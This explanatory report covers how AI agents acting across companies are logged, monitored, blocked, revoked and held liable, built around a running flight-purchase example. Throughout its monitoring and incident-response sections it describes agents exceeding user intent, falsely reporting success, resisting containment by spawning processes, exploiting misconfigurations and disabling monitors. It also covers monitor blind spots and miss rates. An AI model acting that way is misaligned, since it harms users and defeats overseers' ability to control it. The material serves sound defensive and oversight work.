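Storage is unlikely to be the main expense. Sharif recommends a limit of 64 kilobytes per record, and a million records of that size would fit on an ordinary laptop. Paying people to review held calls and investigate complaints costs much more, as does persuading every company in a chain to support the same format.

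Nian and colleagues suggest saving money by recording selectively and keeping only the fields that the rules require. This works for rules that the deployer already has. But if a new kind of dispute depends on a field that wasn't kept, such as the cheaper fares that the agent rejected, nobody can recover it later.

Privacy is the harder objection, because an auditor may need the traveler's exact words to reconstruct the flight purchase. Flanagan's concern over what agents reveal about a person's goals therefore applies to stored prompts too. Kühlewind and Birkholz add that identifiers linking records across companies can reveal how many steps a task had and who took part, even to a company that never receives the prompt.

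To keep conversations private, a deployer can put only a hash of each one in the shared log and keep the text under its own control. An auditor can later ask for the text and check it against the hash. Readers of the log can still see that an interaction took place and when. Hashes of short or predictable content also give little protection, because a reader can hash every likely fare or date of birth until one matches. Adding a long random value to the content before hashing prevents this, as long as that value stays secret.

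Sharif's format uses hashes throughout, even for a tool's parameters. The log would then show that the agency's agent called the airline but not which cabin it requested, and the auditor would need the agency to produce the original request. If the agency has lost it, the hash proves only that some request existed.

Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the linking identifiers so that only chosen auditors can read them, or using a different identifier for each service. At its boundary, a company could replace the list of earlier agents with an opaque code and keep the key to itself. The airline would then not learn which assistant the traveler uses, but it would need the agency's help to investigate a suspicious booking.

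Deletion conflicts with the hash chain more directly. If the traveler demands that the agency erase a prompt stored in record 1, removing the record breaks every later link. Sharif proposes a *tombstone*, an entry that replaces the deleted content while preserving the chain. The tombstone must keep the original record's hash, which an auditor can no longer recompute because the contents are gone. A dishonest agency could therefore delete an embarrassing record and claim that the traveler requested it, unless someone else confirms the request.

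Nian and colleagues concede they have not established which privacy measures leave enough detail for an audit. If the agency deletes the prompt and the traveler disputes the fare a month later, the remaining hash can verify any copy the traveler kept, but it cannot restore the text.

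## Monitoring agents while they act

The agency's agent asked for a $1,900 seat at 3:01 p.m. A good record would still show the request weeks later, but a monitor would have to catch it within seconds. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses *monitorability* to mean how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. It warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

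### From an action to an alarm

A monitor receives information, tests it and triggers a response. In the flight case, it could compare the traveler's instruction ("$400 at most") with the proposed purchase and hold the purchase until the traveler confirms it. A monitor that received only the proposed purchase would have no limit to compare the price with, and one that ran after the sale could only send an alert.

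Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that many people now use. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software, and it originally asked the user to approve each risky command. In auto mode, a second AI model called the *classifier* takes over most of these approvals:

1. Low-risk actions, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check.
2. For riskier ones, such as commands and web requests, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls.
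3. It gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the answer is to block, the classifier looks at the same information again and reasons in writing before it decides.
5. If it still blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user what to do. If no user is present, it ends the process.

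The classifier does not receive the agent's own explanations, because an agent could argue that a dangerous step was safe or that the user had already agreed to it. It does not receive the tools' output either, since hostile instructions usually arrive that way. A separate program scans this output before the agent reads it and adds a warning if the output looks like an attempted hijack. As a result, the classifier sometimes lacks context. If the agent cancels a job by number, for example, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. The classifier performed worse when Anthropic tried giving it the missing material.

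The first agent's instructions to a sub-agent look like a user's if a monitor has access only to the sub-agent's session, so everything seems authorized. The classifier therefore checks each task when one agent hands it to another, and reviews the sub-agent's actions before the results go back. These checks are possible because the same software runs both agents, so the agency could not apply them to the airline's agent.

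### Fixed rules and unusual behavior

The simplest monitor applies fixed rules, such as "hold any fare above $400". Rules are fast and predictable, and anyone can check why one raised an alarm. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a rule-based monitor that took a median of seven millionths of a second per run, compared with 3.6 seconds for the agent's model. When the monitor's best set of rules raised an alarm, the agent was wrong 85% of the time, compared with 56% overall. Only 24% of another set's alarms were correct, partly because a pattern meant to find numbers also matched numbered lists and parts of dates. The paper concludes that the monitor is a filter that takes little computation and catches one kind of failure, errors in carrying out tool calls.

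Rules work less well on language. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026) points out that small differences in wording can lead an agent to make very different tool calls, so filters that look for known patterns miss many attacks. A price limit is easy to check because a price is a number, but no comparable pattern identifies an unsuitable flight.

Statistical monitors learn what an agent normally does and flag departures from it. If the agency's agent has sold thousands of economy tickets and very few in business class, the $1,900 seat stands out even though no rule covers cabin class. But a monitor can also flag a business-class ticket that the traveler wanted, and it will miss bad connections if the agent has always chosen them.

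Normal behavior also differs between agents. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) collected 2,823 runs of agents using real tools. Its main monitor scored 0.527 when it was calibrated on one small model and then used on another doing a matched task. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 means ranking every failed run above every healthy one. The monitor also raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on the new model, its score rose to 0.885. Deployers who replace an agent's model should therefore expect to recalibrate the monitor too.

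### AI models that review actions

A language model can compare an action with an instruction that nobody has turned into rules. For example, it might flag a flight as useless because it lands after the traveler's meeting, if the model's input mentions the meeting. Its accuracy varies widely from test to test.

In the same study, an AI judge caught 54.8% of failures and wrongly flagged 5.2% of healthy runs, while the design had assumed 90% and 2%. With the measured rates, the share of detections that the system recovered by consulting the judge fell from 82% to 43%.

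Confident language can also mislead an AI judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined *false success*, where an agent reports finishing a task that it has not finished. In one set of tests, where each monitor could flag 10% of the runs, a simple detector based on the structure of a run caught 72% of the false successes, while the best AI judge caught 13%. The detector also ran more than 3,000 times faster, but half of its flags were false alarms. The two methods caught partly different cases, which is a reason to use both.

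Anthropic's classifier did much better on Anthropic's own data. Its quick first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by employees. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The dangerous actions came from 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

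*Measuring the Permission Gate* tested this weakness with deliberately ambiguous requests. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far and wrongly blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. Among actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70.3% and wrongly blocked 31.9%, respectively. An AI model labeled the actions, with some human verification. Most real requests are clearer than these, so 81% is a poor estimate of the everyday miss rate, but the result is a reason for caution with vague instructions like "clean this up".

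Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of coding work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier missed 7% of these attacks after the changes, down from 12%. Part of the test set remained hidden from Anthropic, which makes the improvement more convincing.

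Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, made 720 prompt-injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence that the monitor works, because the models resisted nearly every attack even without auto mode, when the average success rate was only 0.09%.

### Reading a model's reasoning and internal activity

A model's written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, does not reliably explain the model's behavior, but it may show a plan before any action does. A monitor that reads it could therefore raise an alarm earlier.

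*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring whether a person can follow a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning contains everything the model needed to reach its answer. The test does not cover models that try to hide their reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls the opportunity to monitor this reasoning "fragile" and asks what kinds of training and model design would make it less useful to a monitor.

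Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that mainly reads a model's written reasoning may therefore get worse as models improve.

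The main alternative is to inspect a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it works. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text. But on December 3, Lindsey's team said these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The tools also require access to the model's internals, so an airline could not use them on an agent that contacts it.

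### Human review

People can ask what a user meant and take responsibility for a decision, but they are much less dependable at approving a long series of routine requests. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Most prompts are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show that people have stopped reading them.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

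Human approval added very little to the classifier. Auto mode stopped 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed. Using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. However, the testers were not working on their own projects, and might have read more carefully if their own work had been at risk. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it was making auto mode the default. It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

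### Ten harmful actions in a million

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,990 | 999,990 |
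| Total | about 1,009 | about 998,991 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9 of about 1,009 alarms are real. Checking every alarm for five minutes would take 84 hours a day, enough work for more than ten full-time reviewers. Reviewers would find it hard to stay attentive because they could dismiss every alarm unread and be right 99% of the time.

Catching more of the harmful actions barely raises the share of alarms that are real. Even if the monitor caught all 10, only one alarm in 101 would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 109 alarms, of which one in 12 would be real.

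A second check that dismisses 95% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones would also help, leaving reviewers about 58 alarms a day, roughly one in seven of them real. In Anthropic's own tests, its second stage performed about this well. But the second check wrongly dismisses about one of the nine harmful actions that the first caught, and it cannot recover the one that the first missed.

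Automatic blocking avoids the queue, but it would stop about 1,000 legitimate actions a day in this example. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a block. If errors are independent, an agent that takes 500 checked actions at Anthropic's false-alarm rate of 0.4% has about an 87% chance of at least one wrongful block. If each block ended the session, few long tasks would finish. Auto mode lets the agent try another way, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. Wrongly blocking a payment for medicine could do more harm, and a person would need to be able to release the payment quickly.

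These rates also apply only if the monitor judges each action separately. Several actions that look harmless can together cause harm, and a monitor that never considers them together will miss it, however good its rates are.

### What laboratories report about their own monitors

OpenAI's internal figures suggest that the number of alarms can be manageable. IT Brief UK reported in March that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations, or around seven a day, triggered moderate alerts, and none triggered the highest level. Many of these conversations came from staff deliberately testing the system.

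OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, along with others they might have missed. This is encouraging but a fairly weak test, because employees can report only what they notice. The figures do not show how many harmful actions both the employees and the monitor missed.

By October, OpenAI had several layers of monitoring. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as probes that read a model's activations, a model that reviews what the agent did, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation, and finally a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic.

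Outsiders have had little chance to check these monitoring systems. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test specific claims. The evaluators would check whether monitors cover every internal use of agents, whether they would detect a model running without authorization, and whether they can be trusted. Developers often build monitors from their own internal models, so an agent and its monitor could share faults. Apollo Research has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

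### Who can see what

The laboratories have an unusually good view of their own agents. Agents that work across companies leave each party with only part of the picture:

| Who watches | What they can see | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Its own agents' instructions, tool calls and results | What other companies' agents do with a request |
| Developer | Requests to its model from many customers | Agents on other developers' models, or on copies of its own open-weight model |
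| Receiving service | Requests that many agents send to it | The principal's instructions, and what the same agents do elsewhere |

In the flight case, the travel assistant's deployer could have a monitor that works perfectly and still finds nothing wrong, because the deployer knows about the $400 limit but not about the agency's request to the airline. The same is true of the airline's monitor, since the airline sees the request but not the limit.

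The gap is larger when harm comes from many agents at once. Suppose an airline lets customers hold a seat for free, and 180 assistants each hold one on a 180-seat flight while they compare fares. People who need to travel then cannot buy a ticket. Every assistant followed its instructions, so a monitor that looks at one agent has nothing to flag. The airline could catch this by counting holds per flight, but it could not tell whether the same thing was happening to its competitors. A developer might notice if most of the assistants used its model, but probably not if they were spread over five models.

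Reid and colleagues divide agent systems by how much governance the agents share. If one organization controls every agent, it can monitor the whole system. If several companies use a marketplace with agreed rules, the rules can require them to share data. The open internet has no central authority, and failures can appear across whole populations of agents.

Companies find it hard to share information even when they are willing. NIST held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers on monitoring AI systems after their release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists a lack of information sharing about incidents and difficulty with logging across distributed infrastructure among the main problems. Airlines could share counts of the seat holds without names or itineraries, but resolving a dispute about one booking requires much more detail.

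### When monitoring becomes surveillance

A monitor has to read an agent's instructions to check whether the agent followed them, so Flanagan's privacy concern applies here too. An employer could install a monitor to catch dangerous commands and later use it to see which employees are looking for other jobs. The concern is more serious when the developer does the monitoring, because the company best placed to notice a pattern across thousands of customers can also read the most about them.

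One way to limit monitoring is to collect less data. Anthropic's classifier was more accurate without the agent's messages and the tools' output, though it still reads every message from the user. A deployer can also skip monitoring for low-risk actions, or send an outside monitor only the facts it needs, such as the spending limit and the proposed price.

Another option is to have a program read everything and show people only what it flags. This protects most users, but when harmful actions are rare, most flags are false alarms. In the example above, strangers would read material from about 1,000 harmless actions a day to find nine harmful ones. More accurate flagging would therefore also protect privacy. Reviewers could start with the action and the reason it was flagged, and open the full conversation only if they still cannot decide. Short retention periods and a ban on using the material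 for advertising or employee evaluations would limit what happens to it afterwards, though users would need some way to verify that the company complied.

When Anthropic compared harm in auto mode with harm under manual approval, it used flagged sessions only from accounts that had opted in to data use for training and analysis. An opt-in is reasonable for research on past sessions, but it would not work for a live check on payments, because a fraudster could decline.

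## Blocking, revoking and shutting down agents

A monitor that flags the $1,900 seat helps the traveler only if something can still stop the purchase. An *enforcement point* is the place in a system where software allows or blocks an action. It should be outside the agent, because an agent that follows a hidden instruction to buy the seat may also ignore an instruction to check the price first.

### Checking a request before it goes out

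One common enforcement point is a *gateway*, a separate program between the agent and the services it calls. If the agency used one, a purchase would go like this:

1. The agent describes the purchase, including the flight, cabin, price and refund terms.
2. The gateway checks that the agent's token is valid and reads the permissions in it.
3. It compares the purchase with those permissions.
4. It allows the request, blocks it, changes it, or holds it until a person decides.
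5. If the request may go ahead, the gateway adds the credential for the airline and sends it.

This would not have protected the traveler in the flight case. The delegation to the agency's agent lacked the $400 limit, so the agency's gateway would have had nothing to compare the price with. A gateway on the assistant's side could have caught the problem earlier by refusing to send a delegation without the limit.

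Changing a request works best when the safe version is obvious. For example, a gateway can remove a passport number from a message to a hotel. Replacing business class with economy is riskier, because the cheaper ticket may have different baggage or refund terms that nobody has considered. The gateway also has to report the change to the agent, or the agent may plan the rest of the trip around the wrong ticket.

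When a person approves a held request, the approval should cover only that exact request. Suppose the traveler approves a seat at $390 and the agent then submits one at $1,900. If the gateway has stored only "purchase approved", it will let the second request through. It can prevent this by storing a hash of the approved request and rejecting any request whose hash doesn't match.

A gateway also works only if the agent can't get around it. An agent that can run commands on a machine with open internet access could contact the airline directly, so the deployer has to block every other network route and keep the airline's credential out of the agent's reach. Commercial products now include such controls. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a platform that combines Nvidia's OpenShell controls, which apply while an agent runs, with optional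 hardware monitoring.

Blocking everything is often unnecessary. The *Incident Response Playbook for Agent Systems* from agent-axiom recommends preparing narrower measures, such as disabling one capability, requiring approval for one type of action, or pausing changes to the agent's memory. The agency could then stop its agent from buying tickets but let it keep answering questions about fares. According to the playbook, people who haven't prepared such measures spend the incident arguing over who may shut something down.

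### Why a revoked agent can keep working

If the alarm comes in the middle of a task, the deployer can revoke the agent's access. The *AI agent incident response runbook* from Reco, a security vendor, lists three ways to do this, starting with the fastest: revoking the agent's credential, disabling the app or plugin through which it connects, or suspending the underlying account. Disabling the app cuts off everyone who uses it.

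None of these necessarily takes effect at once. Many services check a token offline, which means they verify the signature and the expiry time without contacting the issuer. The signature on a revoked token is still correct, so the service keeps accepting the token until it expires. The greatest possible number of further requests is:

requests per second × seconds until the service stops accepting the token

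An agent that makes five requests a second with a new 60-minute token can make 5 × 3,600 = 18,000 more requests. With a five-minute token, it can make 1,500. The table compares these with other ways of checking, using example delays:

| How the service checks | Longest delay | Further requests |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, 60-minute token | 3,600 seconds | 18,000 |
| Offline, 5-minute token | 300 seconds | 1,500 |
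| Status list, downloaded every minute | 60 seconds | 300 |
| Signal from the issuer within two seconds | 2 seconds | 10 |
| Query to the issuer at every request | Almost none | Only those already under way |

These are worst cases. If revocation comes at a random point in a token's life, the average number of requests is half as high, or 9,000 and 750 for the two offline checks. But even 750 requests could cost $300,000 if each buys a $400 ticket, so agents with short-lived tokens still need a limit on total spending.

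The figures also apply only if the agent cannot renew its access. Many programs hold a *refresh token*, a longer-lived credential that they exchange for new access tokens. Reco warns that refresh tokens and saved sessions can survive an incomplete revocation, and advises checking that the agent has lost access.

If services check every request with the issuer, revocation takes effect almost immediately, but the issuer has to handle far more traffic. A thousand agents making five requests a second each would generate 5,000 queries a second. With five-minute tokens that services check offline, the issuer would handle only about three renewals a second.

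The issuer also becomes a point of failure. A server that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. During that time, the airline must either refuse every agent or accept tokens without checking them with the issuer. A reasonable compromise is to check tokens offline for fare searches and query the issuer only for purchases, which are rarer and do more harm when they go wrong.

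### Status lists and shared signals

A *status list* lets a service check for revocation without asking the issuer about each token. The issuer publishes a signed file with one bit per token, and each token contains the position of its bit. The airline downloads the file regularly and looks up the bit, which is 0 if the token is valid and 1 if the issuer has revoked it. A list covering a million tokens takes up 125 kilobytes before compression.

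Because the airline downloads the whole list, the issuer doesn't learn which traveler's token the airline is checking. The airline can also keep using its last copy for a while if the issuer's server fails. But a list that the airline downloads every five minutes adds almost nothing if tokens expire after five minutes. Status lists are most useful for credentials that last for days or months.

With *shared security signals*, the issuer contacts the services instead. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework specifies how companies can send each other signed notices of security events. The airline would first arrange to receive notices about the agency's agents. When the agency revoked an agent, its server would send the airline a notice identifying the agent or session. The airline would then verify the signature, end the session and reject the remaining tokens.

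This can take seconds, but it depends on a relationship between the companies. A website the agency has never dealt with will not receive the notice. The agency also can't force the airline to act on it, and may be reluctant to tell a business partner that its agent has malfunctioned. The airline must accept the agency's notices only when they concern the agency's own agents. Otherwise an agency could disable a competitor's agents with a false report.

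Sometimes an outsider discovers the problem first. According to GitHub's *Responding to security incidents*, anyone who knows the full value of certain types of token can revoke them. This gives outsiders only limited new power, since anyone who has the token could already misuse it.

### Revoking a parent and its sub-agents

The traveler might change their mind and withdraw permission at 2:55 p.m., three minutes after the assistant passed the task to the agency's agent. Revoking the assistant's token does not generally cancel the one exchanged for it, so the agency's agent could still buy the seat at 3:01.

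One solution is to put an identifier for the traveler's original grant in every token that comes from it. When the traveler revokes the grant, services reject all tokens with that identifier. This works however long the chain is, but a shared identifier also lets companies link their records about the traveler. Alternatively, each issuer can keep a list of the tokens it issued from another token and pass the revocation down the chain. This reveals less, but if one issuer fails to pass the revocation on, the tokens below it stay active.

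The deployer also has to revoke agents faster than they can launch new ones. If an agent launches four sub-agents and each of those launches four more, there are 21 agents to stop. An employee who needs ten seconds for each would take three and a half minutes, during which the remaining agents could launch replacements. The deployer should therefore block new launches and new tokens first, then revoke all existing tokens together. NHIMG likewise advises revoking the parent's identity and every credential issued from it in parallel. It adds that ending one session may leave others active when several agents share an account.

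The agency's and the airline's agents also serve other customers, so when the traveler cancels, those agents should lose their authority for this trip but keep running. The assistant's sub-agents work only on this trip, so its deployer can shut them down.

Few companies know how long it would take to block an agent, revoke its credentials or shut it down. SANS, a security training organization, asks companies how quickly they could replace every credential, human and non-human, and when they last did it "for real rather than on paper".

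### Quarantine, rollback and restart

An agent may keep running without valid credentials. It can still change local files, send messages to other agents on the same machine, or use a password that nobody knew it had. The reliable way to stop it is to end its process from outside, through the operating system or the cloud platform. Tech Jacks Solutions warns that a rogue agent may resist containment by starting more processes, so the platform has to stop those too.

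An immediate shutdown can destroy evidence in the agent's working memory or leave a task half done, for example when an airline has charged a customer's card but not yet issued the ticket. *Quarantine* is a compromise in which the deployer cuts the agent off from networks and tools but keeps its memory and files for investigators. NHIMG suggests that the security team preserve the evidence, the platform team isolate the agent, and AI engineers set aside any documents and tool descriptions that may have misled it. A start-up with two engineers would do better to automate these steps.

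*Rollback* returns a system to an earlier state. It is fairly easy for code and databases with saved versions, but harder for an agent that keeps memory between sessions. NHIMG says corrupted memory can affect later sessions and other agents that rely on the same information. Tech Jacks Solutions recommends finding out when the corruption began, restoring a verified copy of the memory from before then, and rechecking every decision made since. If a false note about refund rules entered the memory on Monday and staff noticed on Thursday, they would have three days of bookings to review. Restoring the older copy would also erase whatever the agent had correctly learned about its customers in the meantime.

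Before restarting the agent, the deployer needs to know why it went wrong. Kovrr's *Agent incident response* argues that most agent incidents have no attacker to remove, because the agent used credentials it had been issued and did what its configuration allowed. The remedy is then usually a change in permissions. Kovrr sells software for keeping track of agents and their permissions, but its argument fits the flight case well. If the agency restarted its agent without adding a price limit, the agent could book the next traveler a $1,900 seat too.

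A sensible test is to replay the request that caused the harm and confirm that the gateway now blocks it. The agency could then restart the agent on a single route, with a person approving each purchase for the first few days.

### The ten US practices for control incidents

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, the most detailed official guidance so far on handling agents that exceed their limits. It uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) where most people would say AI. The practices are voluntary and mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though they may also apply to deployers. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, adds that they especially concern unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards.

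The last column of this table gives illustrations that are not from the document:

| Stage | Practice | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | The agent can reach one test server and nothing else |
| Prepare | 2. Get the organization and its staff ready to respond | Staff rehearse a shutdown on a Saturday night |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | An alarm goes off when the agent contacts an unknown server |
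| Detect | 4. Validate and secure the monitors | A tester confirms that the agent cannot turn off the alarm |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyze evidence | Investigators copy the agent's memory |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | The platform stops the agent and its sub-agents |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Engineers close the network route and test the repair |
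| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | The laboratory warns a company whose server the agent entered |
| Report | 9. Notify government | The laboratory sends an agency an account of the incident |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Other laboratories learn which flaw to look for |

The first practice covers much of what a gateway does. Developers should give agents only the access they need, tell them clearly what is out of bounds, and route any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, preferably with a strict list of permitted destinations. They should use disposable infrastructure where possible and restrict communication between agents. They should also look for ways an agent could keep itself running or communicate unnoticed, especially channels through which it could copy a model's weights or run the model unmonitored. Developers should have a written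 policy for responding to particular scenarios, software that carries out those responses automatically, and mechanisms to block or terminate an agent quickly.

The agencies tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. An agent will probably use a forgotten open port, for example, so developers should not rely on such mistakes going unnoticed. They should test their controls with both people and AI systems, but use AI for simulated attacks only where a stray action could not harm critical systems.

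To prepare, organizations should define warning signs and severity scores, run drills, give affected outsiders a way to report problems, and work with independent auditors. The agencies list severity scores as an area for future work, so for now two laboratories may rate the same incident differently.

Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the agencies recommend shutdown policies that govern when to take a model or test offline. They also recommend that executives be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and make those decisions only after hearing about the risks.

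### What counts as a control incident

The document defines a *control incident* as an event in which one or more agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator has imposed. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. An event can be a control incident even if nobody outside the organization is harmed. A *near-miss* is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

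Under this definition, the cause of the business-class purchase matters more than the traveler's $1,900 loss. If the agency had set a $400 limit and its agent bypassed it to get a better seat, the purchase could be a control incident, and the document gives unauthorized financial transactions as an example. But if a hidden instruction on a web page led the agent to buy the seat, the agencies would regard the purchase as instructed.

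Four days later, the NSA's press release (2026) defined control incidents more loosely, as significant actions with real-world impacts that are outside the user's intent. This definition would probably include the purchase, whatever its cause, but it might exclude an agent that disables its monitor in a sealed test environment, which the document would count. The difference could distort comparisons of how many incidents companies have.

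### Criticism of the practices

The guidance is voluntary, so it doesn't require companies to notify the government. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a 24-hour limit and would let a government agency coordinate emergency containment. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes escalating a developer's loss of control immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm, because the time to intervene is short.

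Near-misses are harder to cover with mandatory reporting because often only the company knows that one occurred. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines reporting in nine safety-critical industries and considers near-misses, mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels as separate design choices. A law could thus require companies to report serious incidents but let them report near-misses voluntarily.

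Johnson also reports complaints that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small research organizations, such as METR and Redwood Research, instead of established security firms. The guidance recommends independent external auditors, but a laboratory could follow that advice and keep its current evaluators.

METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because people cannot read that much data. Johnson interprets the guidance as a warning against this, but the quoted passage is about using AI to attack the controls in a test, not to monitor models.

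Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The complaint seems largely justified. The recommended practices include a channel for outsiders' reports and coordination with affected parties, but both depend on the organization whose agent caused the harm. A small company whose server an agent has broken into may not know which laboratory to contact, and it cannot make a laboratory that ignores voluntary guidance respond.

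How companies should divide the work is also unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a May meeting with more than 400 participants, lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the subjects that still need clarifying.

### Actions that nobody can undo

The agency can cancel a seat reservation, but it cannot take back the traveler's passport number once a stranger has seen it. Sent emails, published files and some money transfers also cannot be taken back. Revocation prevents further actions of this kind but does not undo those already taken.

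The best protection is to delay the irreversible step. The agency's agent could reserve a seat and pay ten minutes later, unless a monitor or the traveler objected. The traveler might occasionally lose a cheap fare this way. For actions that cannot wait, a low limit on the money or data involved at least keeps the loss small.

Whether an action is reversible also depends on the system in which the agent acts. A deleted customer database can be restored from a recent backup, unless the agent had permission to delete the backup and did so. A deployer who labels actions as safe because a backup exists therefore has to deny the agent access to that backup.

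### Machines that nobody will switch off

All of these measures work only if someone who controls the machine wants to stop the agent. A fraudster running an open-weight model on a private computer doesn't want to stop it, and the model's developer can't cut off access because the model doesn't depend on the developer's servers.

Others can still make the agent less useful. The airline can refuse its requests, a bank can freeze the account it pays from, and a hosting company can shut down a rented server. But each has to recognize the agent and decide to act, and the fraudster can move to a new account or a host in another country. Because these measures are limited and a developer cannot revoke weights once they are on someone else's computer, the US practices pay particular attention to channels for copying weights.

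Operators can prepare for an agent being abandoned by issuing it permissions that expire unless a person renews them, say, once a month. If the agent is abandoned, it loses access to other services within a month, even if its process keeps running.

### Wrongful blocks and the power of the switch

A wrongful block can do far more harm than the action it was meant to prevent. Suppose the agency sells 2,000 tickets a day through agents that all share the name "booking/sales-agent". If the airline blocks that name for two days over one disputed seat, the agency may lose 4,000 sales. If each copy or customer had a separate name, the airline could block fewer agents. GitHub's *Respond to a security incident* similarly says that revoking one user's access is less disruptive than a bulk lockdown and still contains the threat, if the company knows which account is at fault.

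Someone whose agent is wrongly blocked needs to know that it has been blocked, roughly why, and whom to contact. In urgent cases, that contact must be able to lift the block within minutes. A full explanation would help fraudsters avoid the next block, so a service might disclose only the general reason, such as "unusual spending". While an appeal is pending, the service could let the agent continue with a person approving each action.

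Blocking also gives companies power over their competitors and customers. An airline with its own travel assistant could block rival assistants and call it a security measure. A model provider can disable thousands of businesses' agents at once, sometimes when the businesses most need them. SANS asks security teams whether they could switch to their own computing capacity if their model provider refused to process their material during an incident. A government that controls a central blocklist, such as the one in the Chinese identity system, could have even more power.

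Requiring two people to approve a shutdown would make the shutdown power harder to abuse, but it would also slow the response to a real emergency. If the second person took ten minutes to answer, an agent making five requests a second could make 3,000 more. A better rule might let one person block an agent for an hour, with a record of who did it and why, but require a second person's approval to extend the block.

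## Legal duties and liability for what agents do

Blocking the agency's agent protects future travelers, but it does not return this traveler's $1,900. The agent owns nothing and cannot be sued, so the money has to come from a person or company.

Assigning liability can be simple when only one company is involved. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a customer that they could claim a bereavement discount after flying. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the decision because the Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Air Canada had to pay about C$650 in damages. The flight example is harder because three companies ran agents and each can blame another.

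### Four routes to a responsible party

| Route | Who may have to pay | What the claimant must show | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Whoever made the promise | A promise and a breach of it | Accepted terms, the instruction, the offer |
| Agency law | The principal | That the purchase was within the authority the principal gave or appeared to give | Tokens, delegation records, approvals |
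| Negligence | Deployer, developer or receiving service | Carelessness that caused foreseeable harm | Test results, ignored alarms, earlier complaints |
| Product liability | Developer, or a deployer that substantially changed the product | A defect that caused a type of damage the law covers | Model version, updates, design documents, logs |

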